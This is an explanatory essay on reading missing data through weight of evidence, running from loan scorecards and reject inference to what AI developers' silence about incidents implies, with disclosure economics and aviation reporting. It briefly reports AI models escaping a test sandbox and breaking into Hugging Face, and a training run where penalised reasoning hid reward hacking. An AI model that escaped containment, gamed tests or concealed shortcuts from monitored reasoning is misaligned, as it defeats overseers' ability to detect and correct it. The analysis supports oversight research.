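For 600 good and 200 bad borrowers who left the answer blank, the standard error of the weight of evidence (WoE) is 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.26 to −0.94. A lender with a hundredth of the data, 6 good and 2 bad borrowers with blanks, would calculate the same WoE of −1.10, but the interval would run from −2.7 to +0.5. That lender couldn't tell whether a blank indicated higher or lower risk.

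The MathWorks example has this problem. Only 30 customers had no recorded age and 40 had no recorded residential status, both below the 5% that the textbook rule requires. The weights for these two blanks have standard errors of 0.38 and 0.34, so neither is distinguishable from zero, and the nine-point difference between the blanks could easily be chance.

If none of the borrowers in a bin defaulted, the formula divides by zero and the WoE is undefined. Raymaekers and colleagues handle this by adding a small offset. For small bins in general, they pull the bin's default rate towards the overall rate, more strongly when the bin's own rate is less certain. With 6 good and 2 bad borrowers, moving the estimated default rate halfway to the overall rate would change it from 25% to 17.5% and the WoE from −1.10 to about −0.65.

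Finally, the reasons people leave a field blank have to stay much the same, which is hard to judge when nobody knows what they are. *Encoding Missingness* describes a data set of grant applications in which about 10% had no sponsor listed. Of these, 82.2% won funding, compared with 42.1% of those with a known sponsor, so the blank was strong evidence of success. No one could explain why. If the pattern came from an office habit, for instance, a new form could end it without any warning to the model's users.

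Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, measured the damage in a simulation with 20,000 synthetic patients. About half were missing one measurement, and whether it was missing depended partly on a second, unrecorded risk factor. Groenwold judged the models by their c-statistic, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives a c-statistic of 0.5.

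A model with a missing indicator, a variable that marks whether a value is blank, scored 0.699, compared with 0.663 for a model built and tested on complete data. It did better because the blanks carried information about the unrecorded factor. Groenwold then applied the model with the indicator to new patients whose values were missing purely by chance, and its score fell to 0.541, barely better than guessing. The size of the fall depends on the simulation's invented numbers, but any model that relies on blanks is exposed to the same risk.

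Groenwold mainly worries that using the model will change why results are missing. Doctors may not order a cholesterol test for patients who seem healthy, so a missing result is a good sign. Once doctors know that the model uses missing results, they may start ordering the test for different patients. Groenwold expects this to happen more with a printed score chart, where doctors can see what counts, than with a model that runs in the background of the records system.

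Loan applicants have a more direct reason to change their answers. In the income table, reporting an income below £20,000 lowers the score by about 40 points, while a blank lowers it by 79. A low-income applicant who learned this would gain about 39 points by answering honestly, and could gain even more by lying if the lender did not check. Suppose 150 of the 200 bad borrowers who would have left a blank now claim to earn £30,000. The blanks then come from 600 good and 50 bad borrowers, so their default rate is 7.7% and their weight of evidence (WoE) changes from −1.10 to +0.29. Until the lender recalculates, the old scorecard subtracts 79 points from a group that is now safer than average. Meanwhile, the default rate in the middle income bin rises from 7.7% to 11.1%.

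### Good predictions, biased effects

A missing-data indicator, which marks blank answers, can improve predictions and still bias estimates of cause and effect. Suppose a lender offers borrowers a budgeting course that has no effect on repayment. Half the borrowers have high incomes and a default rate of 5%, and the other half have low incomes and a default rate of 20%. Four in five high earners take the course, compared with one in five low earners. A random half of each income group leaves the income question blank.

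Among borrowers with a known income, the lender can compare people in the same income group and will correctly find that the course had no effect. It can't make this comparison among borrowers who left income blank. In that group, those who took the course have a default rate of 8% and the rest have 17%, because most of those who took it are high earners. A linear regression with a missing bin for income averages the two results and wrongly estimates that the course cuts defaults by about 5.5 percentage points. *Imputation of missing covariate in randomized controlled trials with a continuous outcome* likewise explains the bias as a weighted average of an adjusted estimate from the complete cases and an unadjusted one from the incomplete cases.

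Among borrowers with a blank income, those who took the course are less likely to default, whatever the reason. A lender can use that fact to decide whom to lend to, but would be misled if it used it to decide whether to pay for more courses. If the lender had assigned places on the course by lottery, income would not differ systematically between those who took it and those who didn't, and the missing bin would usually not distort the estimate of the course's effect.

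Researchers disagree about how serious the bias is in practice. *The impact of early special educational needs provision on later hospital admissions* used a missing indicator for incomplete background variables. It acknowledges that this leaves some confounding, but cites simulations in which the bias was very small under conditions typical of epidemiology. *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables* simulated filling in missing values statistically and then adding an indicator. The indicator generally reduced bias when data were missing not at random and there was no unmeasured confounding. With unmeasured confounding, it sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. Estimating an effect therefore requires some knowledge of why values are missing, which a lender who only wants to predict defaults often doesn't need.

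### Applicants the lender refused

The "missing" bin doesn't help when the outcome itself is unknown. A lender never sees whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Poon notes that the early scorecards summarised the behaviour of a lender's existing customers, so they reflected the lender's past choices about whom to accept. Trying to work out how refused applicants would have behaved is called reject inference.

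As with the blank rows in a developer's log, the recorded outcomes can't show what the missing ones would have been, and this affects the missing bin too. Perhaps the lender's staff accepted people with a blank income only if they knew them personally, and refused 1,000 others who left it blank. If half of those would have defaulted, the default rate for everyone who left the question blank would be 39%, compared with the 25% in the table. The WoE of −1.10 is right for the sort of applicant the staff used to accept, but too favourable if the lender relies on the scorecard alone.

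Two common methods of reject inference are extrapolation and reweighting. With extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants and uses it to predict how the refused ones would have repaid. With reweighting, the analyst gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. If applicants with certain answers had a one in four chance of acceptance, each accepted one counts four times. Both methods assume that the refused applicants' outcomes are missing at random. That is reasonable if a computer made every decision using only the recorded answers, but not if staff also relied on personal knowledge that they didn't write down. Reweighting also fails if the lender refused everyone with a particular set of answers, because there are no accepted applicants with those answers to reweight.

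In *Can Reject Inference Ever Work?* (1993), Hand and Henley argued that reliable reject inference needs information or assumptions beyond the data on accepted applicants. In *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (2004), Crook and Banasik tested how much lenders could gain from it. Their data came from a lender that had accepted almost everyone, so they could treat some applicants as refused and still know how those applicants had repaid. Even when they treated a large share as refused, a model built from the accepted applicants alone left only modest room for improvement.

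That is reassuring for a lender that only needs to rank applicants, but a model can put them in roughly the right order and still misjudge how many will default. To estimate the default rate among all applicants, the lender needs outcomes for people it would normally refuse. Credit bureaus, which collect repayment records from many lenders, may have data on how some of these people repaid loans they got elsewhere. But those loans had different terms, and the other lenders also chose whom to accept.

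The most direct solution is to accept some of these applicants at random. If the lender made loans to 100 of the 1,000 refused applicants with blank incomes and 50 defaulted, it could estimate that between about 40% and 60% of the whole group would default. The lender would have to take on those 50 bad loans to get this estimate.

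## Can a developer's silence be given a weight of evidence?

A lender can calculate the weight of a blank income box on a loan application because it later sees which borrowers repaid. Nobody has a comparable record of whether AI developers that report no incidents actually had any. An analyst can still calculate the weight their silence would have under an assumed reporting probability.

### One possible incident

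Suppose the question is whether a developer's agent deleted a customer's database last month, and the developer has reported nothing. If no deletion happened, silence is certain, leaving aside false reports. If one did happen, the developer stays silent with probability 1 − p, where p is the reporting probability. With positive values pointing to safety, the weight of evidence (WoE) of silence is therefore

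WoE = ln(1 / (1 − p)) = −ln(1 − p)

| Reporting probability | Odds of "no incident" multiplied by | WoE of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | +3.00 |
| 90% | 10 | +2.30 |
| 50% | 2 | +0.69 |
| 20% | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| 5% | 1.05 | +0.05 |

If a developer reports nine incidents in ten, its silence raises the odds of safety tenfold. If it reports one in twenty, silence raises them by only about 5%. On the codebreakers' scale, that is about a fifth of a deciban, which is too little for a person to perceive by Good's reckoning. Silence reaches one deciban only when the developer reports about 21% of incidents.

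The formula never gives a negative number, so silence doesn't count against a developer with poor reporting, though the developer gains almost nothing from it. Treating non-disclosure as a sign of guilt requires the further assumption that safer developers would have been more likely to report something.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. Suppose those developers would publish one containment failure in ten, and that a particular company is as likely as not to have had one. Its silence would then raise the probability that it had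 had none from 50% to about 53%. A developer may also be silent because it does not know it caused an incident. According to KQED, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests.

The weight also depends on the kind of incident. A driverless car company with a legal duty to report crashes might report 95% of the serious ones, so a month without a report is good evidence of a month without a serious crash. For chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm, the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues imply roughly one publicly reported case per million in 2025, so a lack of reports is practically no evidence that there were no such conversations.

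An analyst who is unsure of p should average the probabilities of silence, not the weights. If p is equally likely to be 90% or 5%, the chance of silence after an incident is the average of 10% and 95%, or 52.5%, which gives a WoE of +0.64. Averaging the two weights would give +1.18, which is too favourable.

A long silence may be only slightly stronger evidence of a clean record than a short one. Suppose 30% of developers never publish anything about incidents, whether or not they have had any. Then even a developer that has had hundreds of incidents has at least a 30% chance of being silent, so silence of any length can multiply the odds of a clean record by at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3.

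### When silence points to the less safe developer

Comparing developers is different from asking about one incident, because a careful developer might have fewer incidents and also report more of them.

Let the safer developer expect λ_S incidents in a year and report each with probability p_S, and let the less safe one expect λ_U and report each with probability p_U. If incidents and decisions to report them are all independent, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of no reports is then e^(−λp), and

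WoE(silence) = λ_U p_U − λ_S p_S

The weight of evidence that silence gives for the safer developer is the less safe developer's expected number of reports minus the safer one's. Silence is therefore evidence for the less safe developer whenever that developer has fewer expected reports. In the table, the safer developer has 10 expected incidents and the less safe one has 40.

| Safer developer reports | Less safe developer reports | Expected reports (safer, less safe) | WoE of silence |
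|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5, 20 | +15 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.2, 0.8 | +0.6 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 50% | 2% | 5, 0.8 | −4.2 |

In the last row, the safer developer has a 0.7% chance of reporting nothing all year, and the less safe one has a 45% chance. The less safe developer is about 67 times as likely to be silent. If a developer was equally likely to be either one before the year began, a year of silence leaves only a 1.5% chance that it is the safer one.

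The reporting probabilities also determine whether a report counts for or against safety. With those in the last row, each report adds ln(5 / 0.8), or +1.83, to the evidence that a company is the safer developer, and a company with three reports has a total WoE of +1.3. If both developers reported half of their incidents, each report would count against safety, with a weight of ln(5 / 20), or −1.39. A regulator who got the reporting probabilities wrong could reward the wrong company.

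A WoE of −4.2 is probably too extreme for real companies, because one company's decisions to report are not independent of each other. If we again assume that 30% of developers of either type never publish anything, the chance of silence is about 30% for the safer type and 61% for the less safe type, and the WoE shrinks to −0.70. Silence then only doubles the odds that the developer is the less safe type.

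It is unknown whether safer AI developers report more of their incidents. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, which summarises a study of 13 AI companies, concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it rather than on industry-wide incentives. Reporting probabilities could therefore differ greatly between competitors, which is necessary for the direction of the evidence to reverse. But the study doesn't show that the companies that disclose more also fail less.

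### What a nil return changes

A developer that had no incidents has nothing to report, so its silence looks the same as that of a developer hiding a dozen incidents. This makes silence harder to interpret than a blank income field on a loan form, because every loan applicant can state an income, even if it is zero. A nil return would let a developer with no incidents report that it had none.

Suppose that 60 of 100 developers had no incident last quarter and 40 had at least one. The regulator at first accepts only incident reports, but later also asks for nil returns, which state that a developer had no incidents.

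| What the developer files | No incident (60) | At least one incident (40) | WoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports only** | | | |
| Incident report | 0 | 10 | – |
| Nothing | 60 | 30 | +0.29 |
| **Nil returns as well** | | | |
| Incident report | 0 | 10 | – |
| Nil return | 54 | 10 | +1.28 |
| Nothing | 6 | 20 | −1.61 |

Without nil returns, a third of the silent developers had an incident, slightly below the 40% for all developers. With nil returns, that share rises to 77%, because 54 safe developers are no longer in the silent group. The WoE of silence therefore changes from mildly favourable to strongly unfavourable, even though no additional developer has reported an incident.

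This only works if filing is routine. If 30 of the 60 developers without an incident had not filed, a blank would be equally common in both groups and would carry no weight as evidence. A voluntary scheme that few companies use would therefore leave silence almost as ambiguous as before.

The other weakness is the ten nil returns from developers that did have an incident. Some of those developers may have lied, and others may not have noticed the incident. A company that never checks its agents can honestly state that it knows of no incidents. A better form would ask what the company checked, so that "we reviewed 5% of agent runs and found no incidents" can be given more weight than "none".

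It should also allow "we don't know" as an answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. A company can now earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. For example, a developer that rents computing power may not know how much energy it used. The same answer would suit a developer that can't see incidents because its customers run the model on their own servers.

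The index also contains something like a nil return. When companies began preparing their own reports for the 2024 edition, several clarified that they used no human labour to create training data. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether these companies had nothing to disclose or were withholding information.

### Why the true weight is unknown

The reporting probabilities in these examples are invented. To measure the real weight of silence, an analyst would need to know how many incidents the silent developers had, and nobody outside those companies knows that number. Even developers that report may disclose only some of their incidents, so one that published three may have had three or thirty.

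There are also very few leading developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies. Suppose we knew that five of nine such companies were safer and four were less safe, and that one of the safer and three of the less safe had been silent. The WoE of silence would be ln((1/5) / (3/4)), or −1.32, which is stronger than that of the blank income box. But if silence had nothing to do with safety, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would still occur one time in six. Collecting data every quarter would add rows to the table, but they would describe the same nine companies with mostly the same policies.

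Reporting habits also change quickly. Of the six companies that the transparency index has scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 out of 100, while IBM's rose from 64 to 95. Some of these changes reflect new scoring rules, since only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. But Wan and colleagues also found that companies had stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but in 2025 it declined to. A weight based on which companies were silent in 2023 could therefore be badly wrong two years later.

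### Are silent developers more like refused applicants?

When developers are silent, the outcome itself is missing, as it is for loan applicants whom a lender refused. Reject inference is therefore a closer comparison than the missing bin. Its main weakness also applies here, because assuming that silent developers fail as often as similar developers that report means assuming that the outcomes are missing at random.

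That assumption is even harder to defend for developers. A lender refuses an applicant before making a loan, so it can act only on signs that the applicant might default. A developer decides whether to report an incident after it has happened, and can stay silent because of what happened. Adjusting for company size, product and country would not remove this problem, just as adjusting for everything on the application form would not help if lenders could refuse people after seeing them default.

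Developers are an easier case than lenders in another respect. A lender can learn how a refused applicant would have repaid only by making a new loan. Any incidents at a silent developer have already happened, and an auditor could look for them in its logs, which may have recorded them.

The comparison also shows that random checks would reveal how often the silent developers had incidents, which is the rate needed to calculate a weight of evidence. The checks would not make silence itself any more informative.

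### Where a missing bin could work

A separate bin for missing answers is easiest to justify when an insurer has thousands of customers. Suppose it asks 5,000 businesses that use AI agents how many incidents they had last year. All of them can answer, since those with no incidents can enter zero, but some leave the question blank. The insurer then tracks which businesses make a claim during the following year. If 8% of those without a claim and 20% of those with one had left the question blank, a blank would have a weight of evidence of ln(0.08 / 0.20), or −0.92.

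Like the lender, the insurer wouldn't need to know the reasons for the blanks, as long as those reasons stayed much the same. But the weight would predict claims rather than incidents, because the insurer's data would leave out harm that nobody noticed or that fell on people who never sought compensation. The weight would also be of little use for the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models, since they differ so much from ordinary businesses.

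A missing bin for those companies would need some other outcome that outsiders can observe, and safety ratings seem an obvious candidate. The Future of Life Institute sent a survey to all nine companies in its 2026 index, and five answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Their overall scores averaged 1.83 (an A is worth 4.0), while the four that did not answer averaged 0.58. Every company that answered scored higher than every company that didn't, though Z.ai's 0.88 was barely above Alibaba Cloud's 0.87.

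But this result is circular, because the reviewers used the survey answers as evidence and whether a company had answered was one of the index's indicators. The pattern is less clear in the Current Harms part of the index, which relies more on safety benchmarks and documented incidents. Alibaba Cloud, which had not answered, received a C− there. Z.ai and Meta had both answered, but Z.ai received the same grade and Meta a lower one, D−.

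### How ratings score non-disclosure

The transparency index gives one point for adequate disclosure on each of 100 indicators, so silence always scores zero. Two of the indicators cover whether the company discloses security incidents and misuse involving its model. They belong to a group of seven on monitoring after release, in which IBM earned every point and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none. A company does not lose points for having many incidents.

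A zero has several possible causes besides a safety problem. For 30 of the indicators, Google acknowledged not publishing the information, sometimes giving a reason such as protecting trade secrets or preventing attackers from tampering with training data. The researchers may also fail to find something a company has published. For the six companies that didn't submit their own reports, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside the human search. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that people had missed, and on an average of eight, it missed information that people had found.

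A company's score also depends on how much effort it puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers prepared. Some of the gap may be because more open companies are more willing to take part. But after the researchers sent out initial scores, companies gained an average of almost ten points by correcting or clarifying their disclosures, which did not make their models any safer.

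The researchers did not treat all refusals alike. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They gave xAI 14 out of 100 without its cooperation because of its importance, but gave no score to Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined to take part. Participation can also change from year to year. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, did not reply to the transparency researchers in 2025 but answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026. xAI had answered earlier surveys but did not answer that one.

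The Future of Life Institute's index has no single rule for silence. Seven experts grade companies in six areas, using public documents and the survey, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. As a result, a blank can help a company, hurt it or make no difference:

- **Fine-tuning and model weights.** If a company publishes nothing about whether outsiders can retrain its model or download its weights, the index assumes that they can't. This is the favourable assumption, since outsiders with that access could strip out safeguards.
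- **Telling governments about incidents.** The entries for xAI and Mistral read "No information found". OpenAI answered in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, so the reviewers knew more about OpenAI's policy than about the other two. For the three Chinese companies, the entries describe what Chinese law requires and not what the companies do.
- **Whistleblowing.** Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation either.
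- **Harm.** Publicly reported incidents pulled down the grades of companies that did well on benchmarks. An incident that stayed secret could not do this, so here the index in effect counts silence as zero incidents.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice when companies control what they disclose. It could not verify companies' claims and had to assume official reports were truthful. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the index's scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

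The transparency index is meant to measure only openness. The safety index rates companies' safety practices on the available evidence, so its scores reflect both safety and openness. Neither index divides incidents by exposure, so neither can be used as a failure rate. Eight companies appear in both, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI take the top three places in each. This agreement is weak evidence of a link between openness and safety, because both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish. The rankings differ most on DeepSeek, which is fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety.

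## Why do developers stay silent, and what happens when silence or reporting is penalised?

A developer that publishes no incidents may have had none, missed the ones it had, or decided to keep them quiet. An analyst needs to know the reason because it determines which incidents are missing. The published incidents will be worse than average if engineers don't bother to report trivial bugs, but milder than average if lawyers hold back anything that could lead to a lawsuit.

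### Which incidents each reason removes

| Reason for silence | Incidents most likely to go missing | Severity of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detected the incident | Slow, scattered or well-hidden harm | Too high or too low |
| Nobody recognised AI as the cause | Harm with an ordinary explanation | Too high or too low |
| It fell below a reporting threshold | Minor harm, and near misses of any kind | Usually too high |
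| Reporting took too much effort | Minor harm | Too high |
| Reporting was legally risky | Severe harm | Too low |
| Someone concealed it | Severe or embarrassing harm | Too low |

Whether an incident is detected depends on how visible it is, which is only loosely related to how much harm it does. A customer will notice within minutes that an agent has deleted a database, but may never notice that an agent is leaking a few records a week.

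Reporting thresholds are the easiest problem to handle, because the analyst can read the rule and restrict the failure rate to incidents above the threshold. But a threshold based on actual harm excludes events that could have been disastrous. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research centre on AI governance, notes that, according to state officials, even the break-in at Hugging Face fell below California's threshold for mandatory reporting.

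Writing a report takes about as much effort for a small incident as for a large one, so the effort mostly discourages reports of small ones. Legal risk grows with the harm, so it discourages reports of serious incidents more. If nobody noticed an incident, an auditor might still find it in the developer's logs, but a developer that wanted to hide an incident might have deleted them.

Several of these reasons usually operate at once, and their effects on severity can partly cancel out. Suppose a developer has 1,000 trivial incidents, 100 moderate ones and 10 severe ones. It reports 5% of the trivial incidents because the rest aren't worth the effort, 60% of the moderate ones, and only 20% of the severe ones because its lawyers object to the rest. It therefore publishes 50 trivial, 60 moderate and two severe incidents. Severe incidents make up 1.8% of its reports, twice their true share of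 0.9%, even though the developer hid four out of five of them. So a high share of severe incidents in a catalogue doesn't prove that developers report them freely.

### When silence looks like the worst case

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions almost every firm will disclose information about itself, even if no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling.

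Suppose five developers had 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 serious incidents last year. Customers know these five totals but not which developer had which. Each developer can publish its true total or publish nothing, and wants customers to think its total is low.

1. If all five are silent, customers assume that each had the average, which is 20. The developers with 0 and 10 can improve on that by publishing.
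2. Customers now know that the silent developers had 20, 30 or 40 incidents, an average of 30. The developer with 20 publishes.
3. The average for the remaining two is 35, so the developer with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 40 is still silent, and customers can work out its total from its silence.

This argument gives a reason to expect safer developers to disclose more, which the weight-of-evidence calculation lacked. It works only if publishing costs nothing, nobody can publish a false total, customers know that every developer has counted its incidents, and customers work out what silence implies. All four conditions are doubtful for AI incidents.

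*Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) drops the assumption that publishing is free. Suppose publishing hurts a developer as much as being thought to have had 12 more incidents, because it takes staff time or reveals something to competitors. A developer now publishes only if its total plus 12 is below the average for silent developers. The developers with 0 and 10 incidents still publish, which raises the average for the other three to 30. For the developer with 20, publishing would be as bad as being thought to have had 32, so it stays silent and is assumed to have had 30. Customers can no longer distinguish it from the developers with 30 and 40. If publishing were as harmful as being thought to have had 20 or more extra incidents, nobody would publish and customers could learn nothing from silence.

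In Verrecchia's model, disclosure costs the same whatever the news. For AI developers, the cost probably rises with the number and severity of incidents, because these affect how much a court might award. That would make developers with the worst records even less willing to publish.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, assumed that publishing is free but that outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has anything to disclose. Suppose that half of all developers have never counted their incidents, and that these developers also average 20. A developer that counted 40 can now stay silent and be mistaken for one that never counted. Developers that found 0, 10 or 20 publish, and those that found 30 or 40 don't. The silent group consists mostly of developers that never counted, so its average is only about 24. If nine in ten developers had counted, those that found 30 would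 publish too, and the silent group's average would rise to about 33.

| Conditions | Totals that developers publish | Totals that they withhold | Average for silent developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free, all have counted | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 12 incidents | 0, 10 | 20, 30, 40 | 30 |
| Publishing is free, half have counted | 0, 10, 20 | 30, 40 | 24 |
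| Publishing is free, 90% have counted | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 40 | 33 |

Dye's model fits AI developers well, since some of them don't know what their systems did. It also implies that better monitoring across the industry would make silence more incriminating, even if developers' attitudes to disclosure stayed the same.

All three models are about totals, which can be good or bad news, whereas a report of a single incident is nearly always bad news. A developer that had only one incident can't show how safe it is by reporting it, because customers will wonder how many others there were. The pressure to disclose therefore applies much more to annual totals and nil returns than to the individual incident reports that the catalogues collect.

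### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

The last condition for unravelling is that the audience thinks through what silence implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either disclose it truthfully or leave it blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more when the guess was accurate, and senders earned more when it was high. If both players reasoned as the theory assumes, a sender would disclose every number except perhaps 1, and a receiver would treat a blank as a 1.

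Senders disclosed high numbers, but they withheld low ones more often than the theory predicts. Withholding benefited them because many receivers were not sceptical enough and guessed too high when a number was withheld. Senders' beliefs about what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more.

A made-up example shows how this can persist. Suppose senders withhold every 1, half of the 2s and a fifth of the 3s. The average withheld number is then about 1.5. If receivers guess 2.2, their guess is 0.7 too high, and a sender with a 2 gains by staying silent. That sender would have no reason to change until receivers lowered their guesses.

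Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. This is discouraging for AI incidents, because a customer who thinks too well of a silent developer may never learn what the developer withheld. Insurers and regulators rarely get this feedback either, though they are probably harder to fool than laboratory volunteers. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

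### Why legal departments prefer no record

Companies know more than anyone about how their systems fail, yet they contribute little to public incident catalogues. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames this mainly on liability. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies and governments to build their own catalogues that would feed a shared system. Eight years later, this has largely not happened.

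A victim who sues for damages must show harm, and an incident record describes harm in writing. In many lawsuits, the victim's lawyers can demand the company's internal documents, a process called discovery. A careful account of what went wrong and why would therefore help those lawyers as well as the engineers trying to prevent a repeat. This legal risk grew in March 2026, when a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

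Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These can lead to the same repairs without describing anything as harm, so an auditor who searched a company's files for "incidents" might find none. These records would also be hard to use for estimating a failure rate, because a bug report may describe the software's behaviour in detail but leave out what happened to the user.

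McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements, in a way that doesn't increase liability. This could make products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders any figures, and it could reduce reporting if lawyers treated everything they handled as confidential. To encourage reporting, McGregor also argues that incident data are the best way for companies to back up a claim that their technology is getting safer. This resembles the unravelling argument and appeals most to companies with good figures.

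### Making a report cheaper than getting caught

A regulator that fines every company that admits to a violation will receive few admissions. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to encourage admissions without making violations cheaper. Suppose the fine is $10 million and a violator has a 10% chance of getting caught, so silence costs $1 million on average. If the regulator charges $900,000 to companies that come forward, reporting is cheaper than silence, and a violation still costs nearly as much as before. The regulator also spends less on finding violators, and companies that report pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

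The scheme fails if a report exposes the company to costs that the regulator doesn't control. Suppose victims would win $5 million in damages once they learned of the incident. Staying silent now carries a 10% chance of losing $15 million, or $1.5 million on average, while reporting costs $5.9 million. Even if the regulator waived the fine, reporting would cost $5 million, so the company would come forward only if its chance of getting caught were more than one in three.

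The same arithmetic shows how legal risk leads companies to hide the worst incidents. With the fine waived and a 10% chance of getting caught, a company saves money by reporting only when the damages are below about $1.1 million. It would report every incident below that threshold and none above it. Whether an incident is missing would then depend on its severity, which "missing at random" rules out. Real companies also care about their reputation, their staff and sometimes the public, so the threshold wouldn't be so sharp.

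A company can't admit to something it doesn't know about, so neither the fine nor the discount affects incidents that nobody noticed.

### What penalties for silence can do

If lenient treatment doesn't bring in enough reports, a regulator can punish companies that fail to report, but they will probably then file many trivial reports too. Suppose a developer had 10 serious incidents and 500 borderline events last year, and reported four of the serious incidents and 20 of the borderline events. A new law fines it for every serious incident it leaves out, but not for reporting too much, so its lawyers file all 510. The regulator now learns of every serious incident instead of 40% of them, which is an improvement, but the number of reports has risen from 24 to 510 with no change in how often the system fails. An analyst comparing the two years would wrongly conclude that the system had become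 much less safe, unless the reports gave enough detail to identify the serious incidents.

A reporting requirement may also lead companies to look less hard for incidents. Suppose a developer has 100 incidents, detects 80 and reports 20. When a law requires it to report every incident it knows of, it cuts back on reviewing its logs, detects only 15 and reports all of them. It now complies fully, but the probability that an incident is reported has fallen from 20% to 15%. To prevent this, the law would need to cover monitoring as well as reporting. GovAI recommends that regulators specify what data developers must keep, which would at least let an investigator look for incidents the developer missed.

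These are predictions based on incentives, and the strength of either effect among AI developers is unknown. Both effects depend on how much a developer gains from its own monitoring. A company that relies on its logs to fix faults and stop attackers would lose more by not monitoring than it would save in reporting costs.

### A penalty on what a model writes

A training run at Google offers a rough analogy. AI models can learn to score highly through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of a task, such as making a program pass its tests without working properly. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they can often spot it because the shortcut is mentioned in the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the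 reasoning.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the "reporting probability" fell from about 89% to 64%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

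These percentages can't predict how companies would respond to a fine, because training adjusts a model automatically, whereas managers weigh legal and commercial risks. But the measurement problem is similar. Anyone who had counted only the mentions would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. Google could tell that it hadn't because it also had the solutions, but a regulator that receives only incident reports has no comparable data to check them against.

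### How aviation made confession worthwhile

In December 1974, an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA also agrees not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it to NASA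 within ten days and have not broken the rules in the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

These terms give pilots a selfish reason to report, particularly when someone else may have noticed the mistake. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude knows that air traffic controllers can see it on their screens. Staying silent is therefore risky, and reporting is an easy way to guard against punishment, much as in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. An AI developer is often the only one with the logs, so the same terms would give it less reason to report.

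The terms also influence which events pilots report. Pilots gain most from reporting mistakes that could have led to a penalty, and less from reporting hazards that were nobody's fault. So although the system collects many near misses that would otherwise have stayed private, its reports are not a random sample of them.

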